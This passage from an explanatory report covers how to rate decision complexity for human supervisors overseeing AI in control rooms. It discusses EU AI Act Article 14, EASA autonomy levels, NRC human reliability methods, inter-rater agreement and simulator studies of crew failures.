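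**No delegation.** If the AI is wrong in 15% of leaks and a is 0.8, the supervisor makes fewer errors alone than with the AI, so the plant should keep the decision with her until the system or the check improves. She loses any help the AI could have given, which matters most when she is tired or handling another alarm.

A plant could try to delegate only the cases that the AI handles well and pass the rest to a person. Xu and colleagues tried this kind of sorting, using the confidence of the AI and of people to choose between their answers. Accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. Perfect sorting would have reached about 78%, because people were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of all questions. Using the AI's confidence did not identify those questions. Sorting by type of emergency may work better if the plant has measured the AI's error rate for each type.

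The plant could also delegate part of a decision. When Xu and colleagues split questions between people and an AI, accuracy rose by 10 points on finding facts and 25 on reading long documents, but not at all on detecting deception. Each figure comes from a small number of questions, but the pattern suggests that each part needs to make sense on its own. In the control room, the AI could watch the ten steady indications for any change. The supervisor should read the tank level, line pressure and pump state together, because each means little without the others.

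### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, but it does not require a complexity rating. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must build suitable measures into the system, identify measures for the organisation using it, or do both.

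As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or overrule it
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state

The article sets no minimum time for checking or maximum number of cases per person, and it does not require the values of a and b. A provider could warn the supervisor about over-reliance and give her a stop button, yet leave her four minutes for a check that takes seven. Whether that would satisfy the requirement for effective oversight is a legal question, but the sheet would provide evidence that she had enough time to press the button and too little to find out whether she should.

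Article 14 requires two reviewers only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance from features such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. Either reviewer can block action on a match, which makes sense if wrongly identifying someone is much worse than missing a match. The same rule could increase errors in a control room, where acting wrongly and failing to act can both cause serious harm.

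These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private plant that installs its system in 2027 could therefore run it for years without Article 14 applying.

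The plant's system may also fall outside the high-risk class. The infrastructure category covers AI that serves as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A power station's system could qualify, but a chemical plant's would need to fall under another part of the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) exclude systems that only support, inform or optimise and do not directly protect the infrastructure, such as software that analyses traffic flow without changing the traffic controls. By contrast, the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres as high-risk.

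On this reading, an AI that starts the shutdown would probably be high-risk, while one that only recommends a procedure might not be. The boundary is uncertain because the draft also includes systems that detect abnormal behavior to protect the infrastructure. The draft appeared in May 2026, before the July regulation changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property, and a wrong recommendation about a leak could do that. If systems that only recommend are not high-risk, Article 14 will not cover one of the arrangements in which over-reliance is most likely.

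### Aviation and nuclear guidance

The AI Act affects aviation indirectly. The July regulation tells the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules about AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working out what this means in practice. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes four levels of AI:

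| Level | Role of the AI | Closest version of the leak decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision | Software that logs the tank level |
| 1 | Assists a person's decision | The AI recommends and the supervisor chooses |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | The AI starts the procedure and the supervisor can stop it |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | The AI works alone |

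EASA states that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The time ratio is a direct way to answer this, because a role that needs 11 minutes is not realistic in an emergency that allows 10. EASA does not suggest that authorities ask for a complexity rating.

EASA also proposes that the effort spent on testing an AI tool should depend on how much people rely on it. If someone fully and independently verifies the tool's output, the tool may not need formal qualification. It is therefore important to record where the overseer's cues come from, because someone who reads only the tool's recommendation, confidence score and explanation has not verified the output independently, even if the procedure calls this step verification.

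Much of this guidance is still provisional. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, these cover Levels 1 and 2, and a further proposal is planned for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA published a draft concept paper that extends its technical guidance to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. For Level 3 operations, the sheet would have no column for a supervisor checking each decision, and the assessor would instead have to rate how well someone could later recover from a failure.

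Nuclear regulation comes closest to using a complexity rating, because task complexity is one of the three base factors in the NRC's method. NRC staff use the method when reviewing licence changes, operating events and inspection findings, so a rating can influence a regulatory decision. But the NRC states that legally binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licences and orders, not in the report series that includes the method.

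The NRC's guidance on AI is less specific. Its strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 describes levels of autonomy, from AI that assists human decisions to machine decisions with no human intervention. In 2024 the NRC and the British and Canadian nuclear regulators published a joint paper on developing AI for nuclear uses. Neither document is binding, so plants are not required to rate complexity under either one.

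Research on digital controls gives a better idea of what an analyst should look for. In *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, Xing and Chang apply the NRC's method to two cases based on real events with digital equipment. Operators who used on-screen controls lost the feedback of seeing and feeling a physical switch move, and their colleagues found it harder to check their actions. The equipment also acted faster, which left less time to notice and correct an error. Xing and Chang note that digital systems can also reduce workload, and that their cases lacked the detail to judge the overall effect.

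An AI system that acts on its own recommendation could cause the same problems. An analyst might account for them under the method's existing factors for how transparent a system is to its operators and how well colleagues check each other's work. The analyst should not assume that the supervisor will recover from the AI's mistakes just because she has a stop button. To stop a wrong shutdown, she needs a sign that something is wrong, enough time to confirm it, and a safe state the plant can return to.

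## Testing a rating and where ratings fail

A second assessor could reasonably have filled in the sheet for the leak differently. For example, if that assessor decided that safety conflicted with output, the supervisor's estimated chance of a bad choice would rise nearly sevenfold. Before a plant relies on its ratings, it should check whether two people produce the same ratings and whether the ratings predict errors.

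### A test in five steps

1. Collect decisions of the kind the plant wants to rate, including some hard ones, and remove any record of how they turned out.
2. Ask two assessors to rate them from the same written rules, without conferring.
3. Calculate how far the assessors agree. If they agree poorly, rewrite the rules and repeat the exercise with fresh decisions.
4. Use the ratings to predict error rates or completion times for new decisions, and record the predictions before anyone attempts those decisions.
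5. Compare the results with the predictions, and with predictions from something much simpler, such as the number of cues.

Suppose the two assessors label 100 decisions as routine or complex:

| | B: routine | B: complex |
|---|---|---|
| A: routine | 35 | 15 |
| A: complex | 15 | 35 |

They agree on 70 decisions, but they would often agree even if they guessed. Each calls half of the decisions routine, so guessing would give them the same label 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

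kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.7 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At 0.4, the label on 30 decisions in 100 depends on which assessor assigned it, which is too many if the label determines whether the supervisor must approve an AI system's action. The 95% range for this estimate is about 0.2 to 0.6 with 100 decisions, and would be about 0 to 0.8 with 20.

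Kappa matters most when one label is rare. In an example from MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research*, two researchers judged whether 52 comments were about a website's appearance. They agreed on 96% of the comments, but because few comments were about appearance, chance agreement was 86% and kappa was 0.73. The gap between raw agreement and kappa could be much wider in a plant. If two assessors each call five of 100 decisions complex, and no decision is on both lists, they still agree on 90 decisions. Kappa is then slightly below zero, because the agreement expected by chance is 90.5%.

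Two assessors can also agree and both be wrong, so the plant needs the prediction test as well. In this invented example, crews attempt each of four new emergencies 50 times:

| Emergency | Observed failures | Predicted from the rating | Predicted from the number of cues | Average of past emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 4% | 6% | 12% |
| B | 6% | 5% | 4% | 12% |
| C | 10% | 12% | 14% | 12% |
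| D | 30% | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| **Average miss** | | **3.75 points** | **6 points** | **9 points** |

The rating does best, though it is off by 10 points on the hardest emergency. Four emergencies are too few to settle the matter, and the failure rates are imprecise, since five failures in 50 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 22%. If the rating no longer beat the number of cues with more data, the plant could count cues instead and save the work of rating. The test must also use emergencies that played no part in producing the formula, because a formula nearly always looks good on the data that produced it.

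### Predictions and real crews

Nuclear researchers have run the most thorough tests of this kind. In the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study, 14 crews handled simulated accidents at a research centre in Halden, Norway, and 13 teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail. Boring, Forester and colleagues note that the study compared methods with data, while earlier exercises compared them with each other. A later US study used four crews on an American plant's training simulator and nine teams of analysts.

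*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* gives the results of both studies ("HRA" stands for human reliability analysis, the field that estimates human error probabilities). These are some of the failure counts:

| Study | Task | Easier version | Harder version | What made it harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International | Close the backup for a leaking relief valve | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | The indicator wrongly showed the valve closed |
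| International | Find and isolate a ruptured steam generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 | A broken steam line and lost radiation readings |
| International | Start emergency cooling in time | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Two wrong level gauges and a weak pump |
| US | Isolate a ruptured steam generator | 0 of 3 | 3 of 4 | An earlier accident that hid the signs |
| US | Protect pump seals after losing cooling | – | 4 of 4 | Alarms from an unrelated fault |

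The researchers set strict deadlines, and some crews counted as failing completed the task soon afterwards. A plant should therefore expect fewer failures in practice than the study counted.

Even without the highest and lowest estimates for each task, the analysts' estimates of how often crews would fail differed by a factor of 30 to 100 for the steam generator accidents and about 10 for the cooling accidents. With a factor of 100, one team might expect a crew to fail once in 1,000 attempts and another once in 10. The smaller spread for the cooling accidents may not reflect better methods, because the analysts made those predictions after discussing the results of the steam generator accidents. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so a plant could not correct a method by scaling its results. Many teams also underestimated the difficulty of the hardest tasks.

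In the US study, the teams' estimates for most tasks differed by a factor of 10 to 30. For the easiest task, they differed by a factor of about 1,000 because of two outliers. Most teams still put the tasks in roughly the right order of difficulty. The evidence is limited because the data cover only four tasks, but it suggests that ratings are more dependable for ranking decisions than for estimating how often people will fail.

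Because most methods in the US study had two teams, Liao, Forester and colleagues (2014), in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, could separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Teams using the same method usually came within a factor of 10 of each other. Where they differed, the method had often left a choice to them:

- They divided the work into different tasks.
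- They estimated different times, and some methods turn a small difference in time into a large difference in probability.
- They disagreed about whether a crew would notice and correct its own errors.
- They chose different factors, or scored the same factor differently, partly because the definitions overlapped.
- Some relied heavily on interviews with plant staff, whose opinions seemed to diverge more as the accidents became more complex.

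Studying an accident in more detail helped analysts understand it but did not always improve their probability estimates. An easier safeguard was to compare the estimates for different tasks and check whether the differences made sense. Teams that did this found discrepancies and sometimes corrected them.

### Whether later methods agree better

*An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes a new method that the NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, developed partly to reduce these differences. The analyst draws a diagram of the steps the crew should take, picks which of 15 types of crew failure are relevant, and follows a decision tree for each. Each path through a tree ends in a probability that a panel of experts estimated in advance, so the analyst has fewer choices to make.

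Liao, Morrow and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the Internal At-Power Application of the IDHEAS HRA Method*, gave five tasks to five teams, one of which was the group running the test. The teams' estimates differed by a factor of about 10 for three tasks, 100 for the easiest task and 1,000 for another. Two of the tasks came from the US study, and the estimates for those covered a narrower range than in that study. Part of the improvement may come from having five teams instead of nine, since fewer teams will usually produce a smaller range even if the method is no better.

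On one task, the teams' probability estimates were fairly close, but the teams named different failures as the most likely. Plant managers who wanted to prevent the error would have received conflicting advice about what to fix.

The NRC's current method, IDHEAS-ECA, has been tested under easier conditions. Cooper and Franklin (2020), in *Applying HRA to FLEX*, report that analysts' ratings of work with portable equipment were generally within a factor of 10 of each other, with a few outliers. But the analysts had helped to develop the scenarios and attended a workshop to reach a common understanding of them, so the study did not test whether independent analysts would agree. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that NRC analysts still could not confidently choose between the levels of some factors and risked counting the same effect twice. The NRC is writing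 a desk guide to help. So far, nobody has shown that independent analysts agree much better than they did in the original studies.

### Failures common to every scheme

A routine decision can stop being routine when a cue is missing or wrong. In the relief valve task, which the researchers ranked as easy, crews had five minutes to order the backup valve closed. Every crew managed it when the indicator was right, but none did when it was wrong, although the required action and the deadline were the same. An assessor should therefore rate the leak again with each important indication missing, and then with it misleading.

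Averages can hide such cases. If the valve indicator is wrong once in 100 accidents, the figures above imply that crews would fail nearly every time it was wrong, but only about 1% of the time on average. The NRC acknowledges that its plant models often use one error probability for several situations, which can make the risk in a particular situation look too high or too low. *Comments on Draft NUREG-2198* (Stetkar, 2020), a review of the general method behind IDHEAS-ECA, warns that analysts may describe the standard accident in full and neglect its variations. An assessor should report the hardest plausible version separately, with an estimate of how often it occurs.

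Adding up factors can also understate difficulty if one factor makes another worse. In the pump seal task, an unrelated electrical panel failed before the crews lost cooling, setting off so many alarms that they were too busy to notice the loss. All four crews failed, and most teams of analysts had underestimated the difficulty. The researchers did not run the cooling failure without the alarms, so the result does not show how much of the difficulty came from the combination. Adding up factors can overstate difficulty if two of them describe the same thing. In the test by Liao and colleagues, one team's estimate was too high because it had counted the effect of missing cues under two headings.

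Experts and novices may face such different tasks that one rating cannot cover both. On METR's own code, contractors were much slower than the maintainers because they first had to learn what the maintainers already knew. A rating should include a note of whose work it describes, and the plant should test it on people with similar experience.

Ratings that people make after the outcome are a poor guide to what they could have predicted. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those who were told the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when they tried to ignore what they knew. The nuclear studies have a similar weakness because the researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty after watching the crews. Their ranking is a fair standard for judging earlier predictions but is not itself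 a prediction.

The NRC's current tables may also look more accurate than they are because of hindsight. Their entries for misleading information and for a lack of guidance to confirm it together imply near-certain failure, which matches the results of the seven crews whose valve indicator was wrong. But the NRC published the tables years after the study, so the match is not evidence that the tables can predict new cases.

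Finally, a rating can become outdated when the AI system changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4, released three months apart, on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. These models are old, but any later update could also make a system worse at a particular task.

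Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, found that updating an AI to a more accurate version could lower the joint performance of person and AI if the new version made mistakes where the old one had been reliable. People kept following the rule they had learned for when to trust the old version. A new display can have a similar effect if it moves or removes a cue that the supervisor relied on. The plant should record which model and display versions each rating covers, and repeat a fixed set of tests after every update.

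### The case against rating

Some researchers think these failures come from the idea of rating itself. David Woods argued in *Coping with Complexity* (1988) that a problem's difficulty depends jointly on the world, the people or machines acting on it, and the displays that represent it. In 1983, he and Erik Hollnagel had proposed studying people and their machines as a single cognitive system. On this view, an assessor who lists the parts of a task before anyone attempts it will miss much of what makes it hard.

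The simulator studies give this argument some support. Crews that began with the same accident took different early actions, which changed the state of the plant and the timing of later cues, so within minutes they faced different tasks. Roth and colleagues similarly conclude that decision-making cannot be separated from noticing, understanding and planning. The wall that surprised the Army commander was a serious problem only because his soldiers had no ladders and the mission depended on speed. A checklist could include each of these facts without showing how they combined.

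Defenders of rating can accept much of this. A rating can include the display, the person's experience and the reliability of the information, as the NRC's method does. It cannot cover every combination, but a plant still has to decide how many supervisors to employ and which actions need approval. Without a rating, the plant would rely on someone's unaided judgment, which may miss the same combinations and is harder to check.

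Good evidence from other fields shows that simple formulas can be more accurate than expert judgment. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies, mostly on predictions about health and behavior, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than experts. This supports using formulas that have been tested against outcomes, but not untested checklists, however sensible their factors look.

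The nuclear evidence is less encouraging. Liao and colleagues asked each team for its own estimate before revealing the method's probabilities. For the easiest task, the teams' own estimates differed by less than a factor of 10, while the method's differed by a factor of about 100. The comparison is not entirely fair to judgment or to the method, because the teams had already used the method to analyse the accidents, and estimates that agree are not necessarily accurate.

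A larger experiment could help decide the dispute. Researchers could choose 20 emergencies and run each with two displays and with both novice and experienced crews. Beforehand, some instructors would predict the failure rates by judgment alone, others would use a rating, and a computer would use only the number of cues. If the emergencies ranked in roughly the same order of difficulty across displays and crews, much of the complexity would lie in the task, and rating the task alone would be worthwhile. If the order changed, Woods would be right about ratings of the task alone. A rating that included the display and the crew could still be useful, but only if it predicted failure rates in new emergencies better than instructors did by judgment alone. Otherwise the plant would do better to spend the money on simulator training.

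The obstacle is that reliably telling a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes about 200 runs of each emergency, and the US study had only four crews. AI systems can attempt simulated emergencies far more cheaply, so researchers could run the experiment on them first. They would need many variations of each emergency, because an agent that fails on one version will probably fail on that version every time. The results would show whether ratings can predict the AI's failures, but researchers would still need human crews to test ratings of the supervisor's work.
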